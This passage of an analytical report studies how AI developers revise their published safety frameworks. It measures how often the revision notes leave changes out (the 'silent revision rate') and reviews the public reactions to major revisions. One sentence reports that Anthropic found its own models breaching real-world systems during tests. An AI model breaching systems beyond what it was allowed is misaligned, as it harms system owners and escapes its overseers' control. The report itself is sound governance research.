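An entry from the same week, about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, was more misleading. The suggested links at the bottom of the page had rotated, and ConductAtlas described this as a shift of emphasis in the card's safety documentation, "removing references to specific prior security incidents and data retention policies". Anyone who read only that summary could reasonably have thought that OpenAI was hiding something. ConductAtlas later improved the software that extracts text from pages, found that the two captures of the card were the same, and withdrew what appears to be this record on 8 October, in *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026).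 It left a public notice stating that its own software, not OpenAI's document, had caused the difference. This was good practice, but the record had stood for about five weeks.

Three entries are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why a reader who gets an alert from a monitor should open both versions before concluding that the document was revised.

Real changes can be hard to interpret too. In *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), ConductAtlas counted 251 modified sentences on 14 July. Nearly all were differences in spacing, punctuation and page breaks. The only update it named was to the section on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic's changelog dated that update 10 July, but ConductAtlas gave 14 July as the effective date. On the page where a reader would check the 251 changes, ConductAtlas (2026) says that both versions are PDFs and that it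 cannot compare their text.

The severity ratings are also limited because ConductAtlas designed them for consumer contracts, so they measure how a change affects users' rights, obligations and finances. A developer could test for biological weapons abilities half as often without affecting any of these, so readers can infer little from a "low" rating about whether a safety commitment has changed. Coverage is also uneven. In October 2026, ConductAtlas was tracking seventeen OpenAI documents and eight from Anthropic, while its monitoring of Google DeepMind was still pending.

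Developers could make outside monitoring much easier by publishing each framework as a separate file, with no menus or suggested links in it, and putting a plain-text copy beside the PDF. The file's hash would then change only when somebody changed the file. The plain-text copy would let anyone compare the wording without first removing page numbers and line breaks. Neither step requires the developer to decide which changes are substantive.

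### Evidence from clinical trial registries

Clinical trials offer a test of how much a complete archive helps readers. Researchers register each trial in a public database, the largest of which is the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. They state the primary outcome, the main measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment works. This makes it harder to see the results first and then choose the measurement that came out best. Researchers can edit the entry later, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every past version public.

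Martin Holst and colleagues used these histories in a 2023 PLOS Medicine study of 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres had completed between 2009 and 2017. All the trials were registered with ClinicalTrials.gov or the German registry. In 23% of them, the trial investigators changed the primary outcome in the registry after the trial began. In 8% the change was major, meaning they added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped one with a secondary outcome.

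Holst and colleagues then compared the registry entries with the published papers for a random sample of 292 trials. In 120 of these, the primary outcome in the paper differed from the one in the latest registry entry. In another 41, the paper matched the latest entry, but the entry had changed since the trial began. Altogether, the primary outcome changed in 161 of the 292 trials, and only two of those papers mentioned the change.

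The 41 trials are the closest parallel to safety frameworks. Anyone who checked those papers against only the current registry entries would have found no discrepancy. An auditor who checks a new system card against only the current framework could likewise miss that the framework had been changed.

Not all of these changes were suspicious, since a researcher might have just clarified when a measurement would take place, and fewer than half of the 161 trials had a major change. The rates come from German university hospitals and can't be carried over to AI companies. But keeping the old entries public throughout was not enough to get the changes into the papers. Versions of a registry entry are also easier to compare than versions of a safety framework, because a registry entry has a labelled field for the primary outcome.

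Some registries do part of the comparison for readers, who can see what was edited without opening the old version. The AEA RCT Registry (2023), which covers social science experiments, shows edited fields in a table with "Before" and "After" columns. In one entry from November 2023, the field for whether the researchers had withdrawn their study goes from blank to "Yes".

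## How completely developers list their own changes

Even when every version of a framework is available, few people will compare two long documents line by line. Most will rely on the developer's revision account. Zhu measured how complete these accounts are using the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that the account does not identify. This appears to be the first systematic measurement of its kind. Across eight revisions with a written account, developers clearly identified just over a third of the material changes, vaguely mentioned about another third, and left out the remaining 30%.

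### How the study worked

Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, counting each re-upload separately, along with nine companion documents and the developers' accounts of their revisions. Five companies, including Amazon and Nvidia, had never issued a second labelled version. The other seven made the nineteen revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of these commitment by commitment. Eight of the twelve had a written account of the changes, and the other four, all xAI's, did not. Zhu did not trace the remaining seven revisions, which were Anthropic's five redlined revisions, its version 2.1 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0.

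Zhu recorded whether each commitment in the old version had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, moved to a companion document or disappeared. Zhu also recorded commitments that appeared only in the new version. This produced 710 rows, each with the relevant wording from the two versions. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass under written rules, and Zhu reviewed the results.

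A further question for each change that was material under the six-part test was whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The table shows the three possible answers for the eight revisions with an account.

| Code | What a reader of the account would learn | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | That this commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
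| Partially announced | That this commitment or its group changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Silent | Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Only the developer's own publications counted as its account of the changes, so an employee's personal blog post did not. A mention of a group of commitments counted if a reader could use it to find the affected passages. For example, "ASL-3 safeguard requirements" was specific enough, but "refined processes" was not.

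### An example of each code

Zhu coded Meta's change at the High threshold, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", as announced. One line of the change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives both the old and new rules, so someone who had never seen the earlier framework could tell that Meta had loosened the rule. The same entry records that the measure for the Critical threshold changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

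In the log, Meta did not mention the "strong additional evidence" it would now require before such a release. A change therefore counts as announced if a reader could learn its direction, even if the developer left out an important condition.

Google DeepMind only partially announced its removal of "2x" from the threshold for AI-accelerated research in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that the company had "sharpened our CCL definitions". CCL stands for critical capability level, Google DeepMind's name for a capability threshold.

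A reader would know from this that some definitions had changed, but not that one of them no longer included the "2x" figure. "Sharpened" could even suggest that the definitions had become more precise. In context, it probably meant that the company had focused them on the most serious threats, which is reasonable. The framework's section on past changes listed only the dates of earlier versions. In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, that section lists the changes themselves, but only those made in version 3.1.

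According to Zhu, Anthropic's account of its first major revision did not mention a change to its commitment to pause. In 2023 the company committed to pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In version 2.0, it wrote instead that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that it could not put in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler interim measures that gave the same level of assurance.

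The changelog suggests the opposite, describing the revision as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. That description is arguably accurate, because interim measures that give the same assurance could well be adequate, and Anthropic had not given up pausing altogether. As late as version 2.2, it promised to pause the training of certain models until it had met its security standard.

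Zhu therefore coded the original commitment as weakened rather than removed. But a reader of the changelog would have thought it had not changed at all. This is worse than an ordinary omission, but the study's codes do not distinguish between the two.

### Calculating the rate

Partial announcements are hard to classify because readers learn where to look but not what changed. Zhu therefore calculates both a strict rate, which counts partial announcements as silent, and a lenient rate, which does not.

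- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

The more useful rate depends on what the reader needs. A partial announcement is enough for a researcher who has both versions and wants to know which passages to compare. A journalist who has an hour and only the changelog needs a fuller account, so the strict rate is closer to that journalist's experience.

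The strict rate, the share of material changes that a developer's written account did not clearly announce, was above 55% in seven of the eight revisions. It was highest for Microsoft's 2026 revision, at 86%, and lowest for Google DeepMind's version 3.1, at 48%, so even the most complete account clearly announced only about half of the material changes.

These rates exclude xAI's four revisions, which contained 88 material changes. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. These higher rates better describe what readers of all twelve traced revisions were told.

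The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. Suppose a developer loosens five commitments in one section and clearly announces one of them. Four of the five changes are silent if each commitment is counted separately, but the section as a whole counts as announced. When Zhu grouped the changes into 170 sections and treated a section as announced if any change in it was, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

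That count is generous because one good entry can offset several missing ones. When Zhu instead counted a section as silent if more than half of its changes were silent, the strict rate was 58%. The rate by commitment is more useful to someone following a single promise, such as a commitment to outside audits, and the rate by section to someone deciding which parts of the framework to reread.

All of these calculations weight every material change equally. Google DeepMind's replacement of the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" counted as much as Anthropic's change to its pause commitment. Governance was the largest category of changes and had the highest strict rate, 78%, but administrative details were not responsible for the overall result. For commitments about how a developer tests for danger, what it discloses and what it does about the results, the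 strict rate was still 61% and the lenient rate 29%.

Thresholds had the lowest lenient rate of any category, at 18%, but a strict rate of 60%. Developers usually mentioned that they had changed a group of thresholds but often didn't explain how, as with the missing "2x". There were only 60 threshold changes, and Zhu did not test whether the categories really differed.

### Lists, prose and redlines

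The strict omission rate was lower for the five itemised accounts (61%) than for the three narrative ones (70%), as one would expect if lists are more complete than prose announcements, but with so few revisions the gap could easily be chance. Zhu went through all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions "narrative", and in 13% of them the gap was at least as large as the real one. On the lenient reading, the two forms had almost the same rate, at 29% and 32%.

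Longer accounts weren't much better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and had a slightly above-average strict rate, while Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 had the lowest rate. Zhu found a weak correlation of −0.24 between an account's length and its strict rate, where −1 would mean that longer accounts always had lower rates. The strict rate correlated more strongly with the number of separate items in the account, at −0.58, which Zhu takes as a sign that listing changes individually helps.

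It may well help, but this is weak evidence. With eight revisions, a correlation of this kind has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A revision with more changes needs more items to cover them, so the number of items per material change should predict the strict rate better than the raw number of items does. Its correlation with the strict rate was only −0.13.

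Microsoft's 2026 revision and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 each came with a six-item list of changes, a few hundred words long, and the numbers of material changes were similar, at 21 and 27. Yet Microsoft's strict rate was 86% and Google DeepMind's was 48%. The wording of the items probably accounts for part of the difference. Microsoft wrote of "adjusting the update cadence" without saying whether updates would become more or less frequent. Google DeepMind used one item to name three groups of thresholds, the higher security level it now recommended for them and the attackers it had in mind. Its changes were also easier to describe openly, because most were new or stronger commitments.

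A redline shows changes without relying on how well someone describes them. Zhu gave all five of Anthropic's redlined revisions a silent revision rate of zero, and checked this by tracing one, from version 3.0 to 3.1. Of 61 commitments, 56 were unchanged, four were weaker and one was new. The redline marked all five changes, while Anthropic's two prose accounts of the revision together fully identified only three.

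One of the other two changes concerned who checks a draft risk report. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would provide comprehensive feedback. In version 3.1, it promised to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback" and added that it might use the feedback to improve the report. The new wording doesn't require the reviewers to be separate from the report's authors. A reader of the changelog would learn that something about internal feedback had changed, but not that Anthropic had dropped this requirement. Zhu coded the change as partially announced.

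Anthropic did not mention the other change in either prose account. Under version 3.0, its risk reports had to cover a model used only internally if the model could pose significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Version 3.1 changed the comparison to the models in a previous risk report. Because a previous report can include internal models, Anthropic might now leave out a new internal model if it has already assessed an equally risky one. But the comparison no longer includes public models released since the last report, so the reports might also have to cover more internal models.

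It is hard to tell which effect matters more, even with both texts at hand, but the rule clearly changed. On its web page, Anthropic described two updates and otherwise mentioned only "smaller edits for style and clarity", which would give most readers little reason to open the redline.

The redline's score of zero is partly a matter of definition. The strict rate requires an account to convey the direction of each change, and Anthropic stated no direction for these two changes anywhere. If Zhu had held the redline to the same standard as the prose, both changes would count as partially announced, and the strict rate would be two in five, or 40%. Readers can often work out the direction from the old and new wording side by side, so zero is defensible, but it assumes that they do so correctly.

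The traced revision was also small. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. Because that version was a complete rewrite, a redline would probably have been mostly one long deletion and one long insertion. A list matching old commitments to new ones would have been more useful.

The changelog for version 3.4 shows what good prose can add to a redline. Anthropic wrote that it had previously promised to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but would now share them with at least 200 employees. It explained that some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely as the company grew. Readers can tell from this entry what changed and that fewer people may now see the full report. Zhu did not trace this revision, so it is unclear whether the entry's five items cover every material change.

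### Whether developers hide weakenings

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve traced revisions. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it somewhere less binding. The share is 70% without the changes that went in both directions, which Zhu's rules count as weakenings. These figures exclude 173 new commitments. New and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber the weakenings, but a new promise to publish something doesn't necessarily make up for a lost promise to stop.

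The more serious claim is that developers are less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. The next table breaks down the changes to existing commitments in the eight revisions that came with an account of what changed. "Weakened" includes removals and relocations.

| Code | Weakened (187) | Strengthened (54) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 57 (30%) | 26 (48%) |
| Partially announced | 69 (37%) | 12 (22%) |
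| Silent | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) |

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If direction made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time (p = 0.022). On the lenient reading, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, and a gap at least that large would occur about three-quarters of the time (p = 0.74).

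Developers left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but they described the weakenings they did mention less clearly. They usually either stated a strengthening plainly or left it out, but were more likely to describe a weakening vaguely, as a commitment they had "adjusted" or "sharpened".

Of the 81 partial announcements about existing commitments, 69 (85%) concerned a weakening. Weakenings made up 78% of all the changes in this table, so a vague entry is only a modest clue that a commitment was weakened, but it is still a good reason for someone checking a revision to open the old text.

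Even the strict gap is less certain than its p-value suggests. The test treats each change as independent, but changes in the same revision share a changelog, often written by the same few people. Zhu raises this problem when comparing forms of account. For weakenings, Zhu looked at each revision separately and found a gap in the same direction in seven of the eight. If the direction of a change made no difference, at least seven of the eight gaps would point that way about 4% of the time, so this result gives the claim some support.

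But several of those comparisons involve very few changes. OpenAI strengthened only two existing commitments in its revision. For Anthropic's version 3.0, the gap was two percentage points and was based on four strengthened commitments, so coding one of them differently could have reversed it.

A single revision also contributes much of the overall gap between weakenings and strengthenings. Google DeepMind's changelog for version 3.1 was the most complete of the eight but also the most lopsided. On the strict reading, it left out all six weakenings and two of the ten strengthenings. Without that revision, 69% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were unlisted, a difference that could easily be chance.

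Zhu considers two explanations for why developers leave changes unlisted. One is structural secrecy, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used in her study of the Challenger launch decision. In a large organisation, specialists each see only their own part of the work, so the people who write a changelog record the changes they had in mind and miss the others. This would leave gaps, but there is no obvious reason why weakenings would be omitted more often than other changes. The other explanation is that organisations tend to show outsiders a more flattering picture than their conduct justifies, which would make weakenings less visible.

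Zhu thinks the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits the second explanation, reluctance to spell out bad news, but declines to infer intent. The lenient result makes that explanation less convincing. So does the fact that, on the strict reading, developers did not mention 62% of new commitments, which they had good reason to advertise. Oversight probably explains many of the omissions, with reluctance also playing some part.

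### How far to trust the rates

Zhu wrote the coding rules, made the final decisions and had a hypothesis about the result. Only language models checked the coding. Zhu repeated the first pass three times and re-examined the 249 rows where any of those runs disagreed with the existing codes. Zhu also had fresh copies of the model recode these rows without seeing the earlier answers.

The checks lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu moved dozens of changes from silent to partially announced. Such corrections don't affect the strict rate, which fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate depends heavily on how specific a mention must be to count, so the strict rate is safer to cite.

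The two AI models that recoded a sample of fifty rows, both also from the Claude family, agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed with Zhu much less on whether each change was announced, partially announced or silent, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partially announced.

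It can be hard to decide whether a company has announced a change. Anthropic dropped a promise to delete model weights between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its policy. The company did not mention this promise when it announced version 3.0, but wrote that it was moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu first coded the removal as partially announced and later as announced, because readers could tell that commitments of this kind had become looser. Either code is defensible. The changes coded as announced therefore include some that readers could infer only from a general statement, and a stricter coder would have found a higher rate of unannounced changes.

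The disagreements had little effect on the totals. On the same sample, the strict rates were 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's.

Shared blind spots are harder to rule out, because all of these coders were Claude models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated readers would be. Anthropic makes these models and is also one of the companies in the study, but there is no sign that the coders favoured it. Its two traced revisions had a combined strict rate of 62%, close to the average, and excluding Anthropic lowers the share of weakenings across all companies from 75% to 67%.

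Eight revisions by six companies are enough to show that incomplete accounts are common, but too few to rank the companies or measure the effect of a law. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before California's duty to justify changes took effect in January 2026 and 67% in the five after it, but the difference could be due only to which companies happened to revise in each period. Zhu gives a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69% for the overall strict rate. This interval treats the changes as independent, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

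There is also no comparable figure for other industries. Perhaps any company that rewrites a long policy fails to list two-thirds of the changes clearly. That would be evidence against the idea that AI developers are unusually secretive, though their accounts of the changes would be no more useful to someone relying on them.

Finally, nobody in the study read the accounts as an ordinary reader would. "Announced" means the information was somewhere in the account, and it would be easy to miss in 14,000 words about version 3.0. Someone who compares the old and new texts can also catch a change the developer never mentioned. Researchers could fairly easily test real readers by giving them a developer's account, asking which obligations had changed and in which direction, and marking the answers against the changes Zhu has already coded.

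## What readers caught and missed in three large revisions

A developer's incomplete account of a revision would do little harm if outsiders quickly found every change it left out. No experiment appears to have tested whether they do, so this section relies on published reactions to particular revisions. These reactions are imperfect evidence, because people can notice a change without writing about it, and one specialist's article doesn't show that other readers understood the change.

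OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each made a large revision between April 2025 and February 2026. The table, calculated from Zhu's counts, shows how many of the changes the companies clearly announced. Weakenings again include removals and moves to less binding documents.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakenings announced | Strengthenings announced | New commitments announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
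| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 11 of 30 | 1 of 2 | 6 of 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 0 of 17 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 13 of 56 | 1 of 4 | 14 of 26 |

OpenAI left only 9 of the Beta's 41 commitments materially unchanged, and Anthropic left only 9 of the 69 in version 2.2. No news story could cover that many changes, so anyone who wrote about these revisions had to choose which changes to report.

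### OpenAI's version 2, April 2025

OpenAI described its revision in an announcement and a changelog of twelve numbered items, which together ran to just under 2,000 words. Journalists reported two contentious changes within a day, both of which OpenAI had disclosed.

One provision that readers caught concerned rival developers. OpenAI said in the announcement that it might respond if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and in item 11 of the changelog that it could then adjust its own safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision on 16 April, the day after OpenAI released the revision.

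The other was OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the risks it tracked. Fortune connected this with a complaint by some members of the European Parliament that a draft of the EU's code of practice had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. Fortune also said that a persuasive chatbot isn't necessarily dangerous. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found, for example, that talking to a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

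Because OpenAI had disclosed both changes, outsiders could go straight to debating their merits. Some critics objected to dropping persuasion, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supported it. The reviewer also liked the provision on rivals, partly because OpenAI had promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and to share information showing this. The reviewer did not trust OpenAI to keep that promise, but thought that a public promise was better than none and that the provision might make it easier for OpenAI to admit its safeguards were inadequate.

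The same reviewer compared the two texts and found that OpenAI had weakened its commitment to outside scrutiny. In the Beta, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the results of its tests for dangerous abilities. In version 2, outsiders evaluate a model only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it. The reviewer called this "weaker but more honest" because, in the reviewer's view, OpenAI had ignored the original commitment.

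OpenAI also weakened a related promise, which the reviewer did not mention. In the Beta, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases", so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. Zhu found that only the discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained. OpenAI did not mention this change in the twelve-item changelog or the announcement.

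A researcher or government with this access can run tests that the company never thought of, while an auditor checks whether the company's own results are sound. The reviewer knew both documents well and objected to the clause that replaced the promise, but reported only the loss of the audits and missed the loss of access.

Zhu also found a new provision in a footnote. Under it, new versions of a model that is below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if OpenAI makes them by fine-tuning the model (training it further), distilling it (training another model on its outputs) or quantising it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run).

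This may be sensible for quantised models, which are usually no more capable than the original. It is riskier for fine-tuned ones, because further training can make a model much better at a particular task. The word "ordinarily" lets OpenAI make exceptions, but a reader of the changelog wouldn't know the rule exists.

### Google DeepMind's version 3.0, September 2025

Google DeepMind described version 3.0 in an 863-word announcement. The company clearly announced eight of the 32 material changes, all of them new or stronger commitments. It described none of the 17 weakenings clearly enough for a reader to learn what had changed. A journalist relying only on the announcement would have had several improvements to report and little reason to look for anything else.

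Researchers found the weakened commitments by comparing versions. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The team, most of whom work at SaferAI, also examined cases in which a revision had made commitments weaker or less specific.

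They concluded that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time "without clear justification". The changes they listed included Google DeepMind's deletion of "2x" from its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

Zhu describes two other ways version 3.0 weakened the framework. Version 2.0 listed the sources Google DeepMind would use to monitor a model after release, so an auditor could have checked whether the company used each one. Version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". It also allows the company to consider marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose, when deciding whether to deploy. Version 2.0 had no such provision.

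The two studies agree about this revision, but they are not entirely independent. Zhu checked examples from Stelling and colleagues' tables against the original documents, then used them to decide how to code difficult cases.

Stelling and colleagues were careful about what their comparison could prove, arguing that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has weakened a commitment or sensibly adapted it without a changelog and reasons. For example, Google DeepMind may have dropped the "2x" because it wanted more room for judgment, or because it found that nobody could measure a doubling reliably. The second explanation is plausible, since Anthropic later admitted that its own threshold for AI progress was hard to apply. But Google DeepMind's readers had to guess, when a sentence in the announcement would have told them the reason.

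Like OpenAI's provision on rivals, Google DeepMind's marginal risk provision lets the company take its competitors' conduct into account. OpenAI announced its provision and faced criticism the next day. Google DeepMind added its provision five months later without clearly announcing it, and the change seems to have attracted much less attention. These two cases don't prove that disclosure caused the difference, because the provisions are not identical and journalists may have been more interested in OpenAI. Still, a company that expects criticism for a clear announcement has a reason to write a vague one.

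### Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026

Anthropic's most important change was to drop its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, and it explained why at length. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the policy had succeeded in some ways, such as by pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, but that the policy's thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected.

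Biology was the main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

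The company gave two other reasons: governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and one company alone might be unable to put in place the safeguards for more capable models. It could have defined those safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead, it acknowledged the problem and made commitments it considered achievable.

The announcement does not contain the word "pause". Zhu still counted the change as announced, which seems fair for readers who already knew the old policy. A reader new to the policy could finish the announcement without realising that Anthropic had promised to stop.

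GovAI, an outside organization, was more direct and said in the summary of its analysis that Anthropic had "dropped its pause commitment". Karnofsky, who led development of version 3.0, also acknowledged in a blog post that dropping the commitment was the biggest change.

The new policy keeps one conditional form of the promise. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it applies only when Anthropic has the least to lose by pausing.

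#### The argument over the pause

Besides the argument that one company's pause achieves little if others carry on, Karnofsky pointed out that even the current protections had taken a lot of effort, that the strictest security standards were not yet achievable, and that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Anthropic had also come to see that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

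GovAI's two authors, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the revision at first and became more positive as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind its competitors.
- It could keep the promise but use an exception to continue anyway, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
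- It could drop the promise, explain why and introduce other measures.

They preferred the last, because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, and noted that the company had not lowered any existing protections.

But they thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown governments and competitors that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Publishing a report that concludes the risk is too high, and then deploying anyway, would not have the same effect. They also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that its risk reports require independent review only in narrow circumstances.

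The authors think Anthropic would probably never have paused. Readers who agree will think the company gave up little, but those who believed its promise to pause will think it gave up the most valuable part of the policy.

#### An exception that many readers had missed

Some of the anger over version 3.0 came from people who felt that Anthropic had made its promise look more binding than it was. Under the first policy, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception considerably, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into making the case to the US government for regulation.

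The exception was in a footnote. GovAI concluded that many people had still read the promise as binding, and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. Version 2.0 also weakened the pause commitment, so Anthropic had already loosened the promise twice in October 2024. Part of the shock in February 2026 was a delayed reaction to those changes. The 2026 revision was a smaller change for people who had followed every version than for people who remembered the original promise.

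Others argue that the commitment was stronger than Anthropic's defenders now suggest. Karnofsky wrote of moving away from "implied unilateral commitments", and much of the disagreement is about the word "implied". In the 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic wrote fairly explicitly that it "will pause training" of certain models until its security was adequate.

#### What GovAI found and what surfaced later

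GovAI's comparison went well beyond the pause. It identified several changes that Anthropic did not mention in the announcement post:

- Anthropic no longer promised a written case on risk for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It had dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.
- Protection against theft of its models by states became a recommendation to the whole industry, where the old policy had presented it as Anthropic's own commitment.
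- Radiological and nuclear weapons were no longer among the risks the policy covered, and references to cyber operations had gone as well. Anthropic gave no reason in the new policy.

Even these specialists left details out of their first version. On 17 March, three weeks after the release, they updated the article with more information about a new commitment to match competitors' safeguards when those are more effective and cost about the same. The commitment improved the policy, so readers can overlook good changes as well as bad ones.

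Zhu's systematic comparison, about six months after the release, found 58 material changes that Anthropic had not clearly announced, including 27 that it had not mentioned at all. In one of the 27, Anthropic dropped its promise to maintain a list of capabilities that needed significant investigation and might require stronger safeguards. GovAI had noticed that cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously kept under "active assessment", were gone, but it did not report that the general promise to keep a list was gone too.

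That promise would have been useful in August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during tests. A list would not necessarily have prevented this, and Anthropic may well have kept investigating cyber abilities without one. But outsiders had lost a published commitment they could have asked about.

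GovAI also did not report a change to when Anthropic must fully assess a model. Version 2.2 set two automatic triggers: a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute" (the computing power used in training combined with improvements in method) and six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Version 3.0 replaced both with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but not the removal of the fourfold trigger, so Zhu coded the change as partially announced.

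The new schedule may be better in some respects. It is simple, and outsiders can easily tell whether a report is late, whereas they usually can't measure a company's Effective Compute. But the old trigger responded to how much a model had improved. If Anthropic made a large advance a month after publishing a risk report, the fourfold rule would have required a new assessment, but the schedule alone would not require another report for up to five months.

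Outsiders were quickest to report changes to what a company would do about a dangerous model, such as whether it would relax its safeguards or pause. The changes that surfaced late mostly affected whether anyone would find out that a model was dangerous. They concerned when to test, which abilities to watch and whether outsiders could examine the model. These changes are less dramatic, but they matter because a company can't act on a dangerous test result if nobody runs the test.

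### Whether noticing made a difference

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. There are some signs that companies responded this way after these revisions, but mostly in how they write their policies.

Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI progress in version 3.1 after readers complained that the threshold was ambiguous. The company also added that it remained free to pause, but did not restore the obligation to do so. Google DeepMind published an itemised changelog with version 3.1 of its own framework in April 2026, four months after Stelling and colleagues pointed out the need for one. Their criticism may have helped, but new legal duties had also arrived in the meantime.

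The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, published the most prominent criticism in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause development at certain danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and concluded that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

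The grades barely distinguished companies that had weakened such commitments from those that hadn't. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, although it had replaced its "Do not release" rule three months earlier. Its rise may still be justified, because a company can get worse on one indicator and better on several others. But if most of the leading companies lower their standards, they can all keep their places in a ranking. Absolute scores like those of Stelling and colleagues avoid this problem if somebody scores each new version.

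Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey of the companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said five of the nine had completed it, after little interest at first. This shows that companies care about their grades, but not that any of them changed a policy because of one. Tegmark also has an interest in the index appearing influential.

Attention can also have unwelcome effects. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything like its risk reports. Meta loosened its rule for High-risk models on 7 April, six weeks after Anthropic's revision. The timing fits GovAI's concern, but Meta may have been working on its new framework for months, and there is no direct evidence that one revision led to the other.

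None of the three companies appears to have restored a major commitment because outsiders noticed its removal. This suggests that publicity alone is a weak check on a company that has decided to loosen its policy and is prepared to defend the decision. Noticing such changes is still useful, because investors, customers and legislators can act only on what they know about, and some of them may take more than a few months to do so.

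### OpenAI's promised rewrite

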